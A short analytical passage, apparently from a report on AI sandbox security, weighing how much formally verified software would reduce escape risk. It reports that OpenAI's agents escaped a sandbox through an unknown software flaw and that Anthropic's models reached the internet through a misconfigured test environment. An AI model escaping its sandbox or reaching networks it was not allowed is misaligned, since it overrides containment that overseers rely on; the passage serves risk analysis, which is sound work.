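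The size of this gain depends on why sandboxes fail. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through an unknown software flaw, the kind of fault that verification can rule out. Anthropic's models reached the internet because people misunderstood how the test environment was set up, and ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes configuration mistakes. If half of the original 1 per cent risk came from such mistakes, perfectly verified software would still leave a risk of 0.5 per cent.
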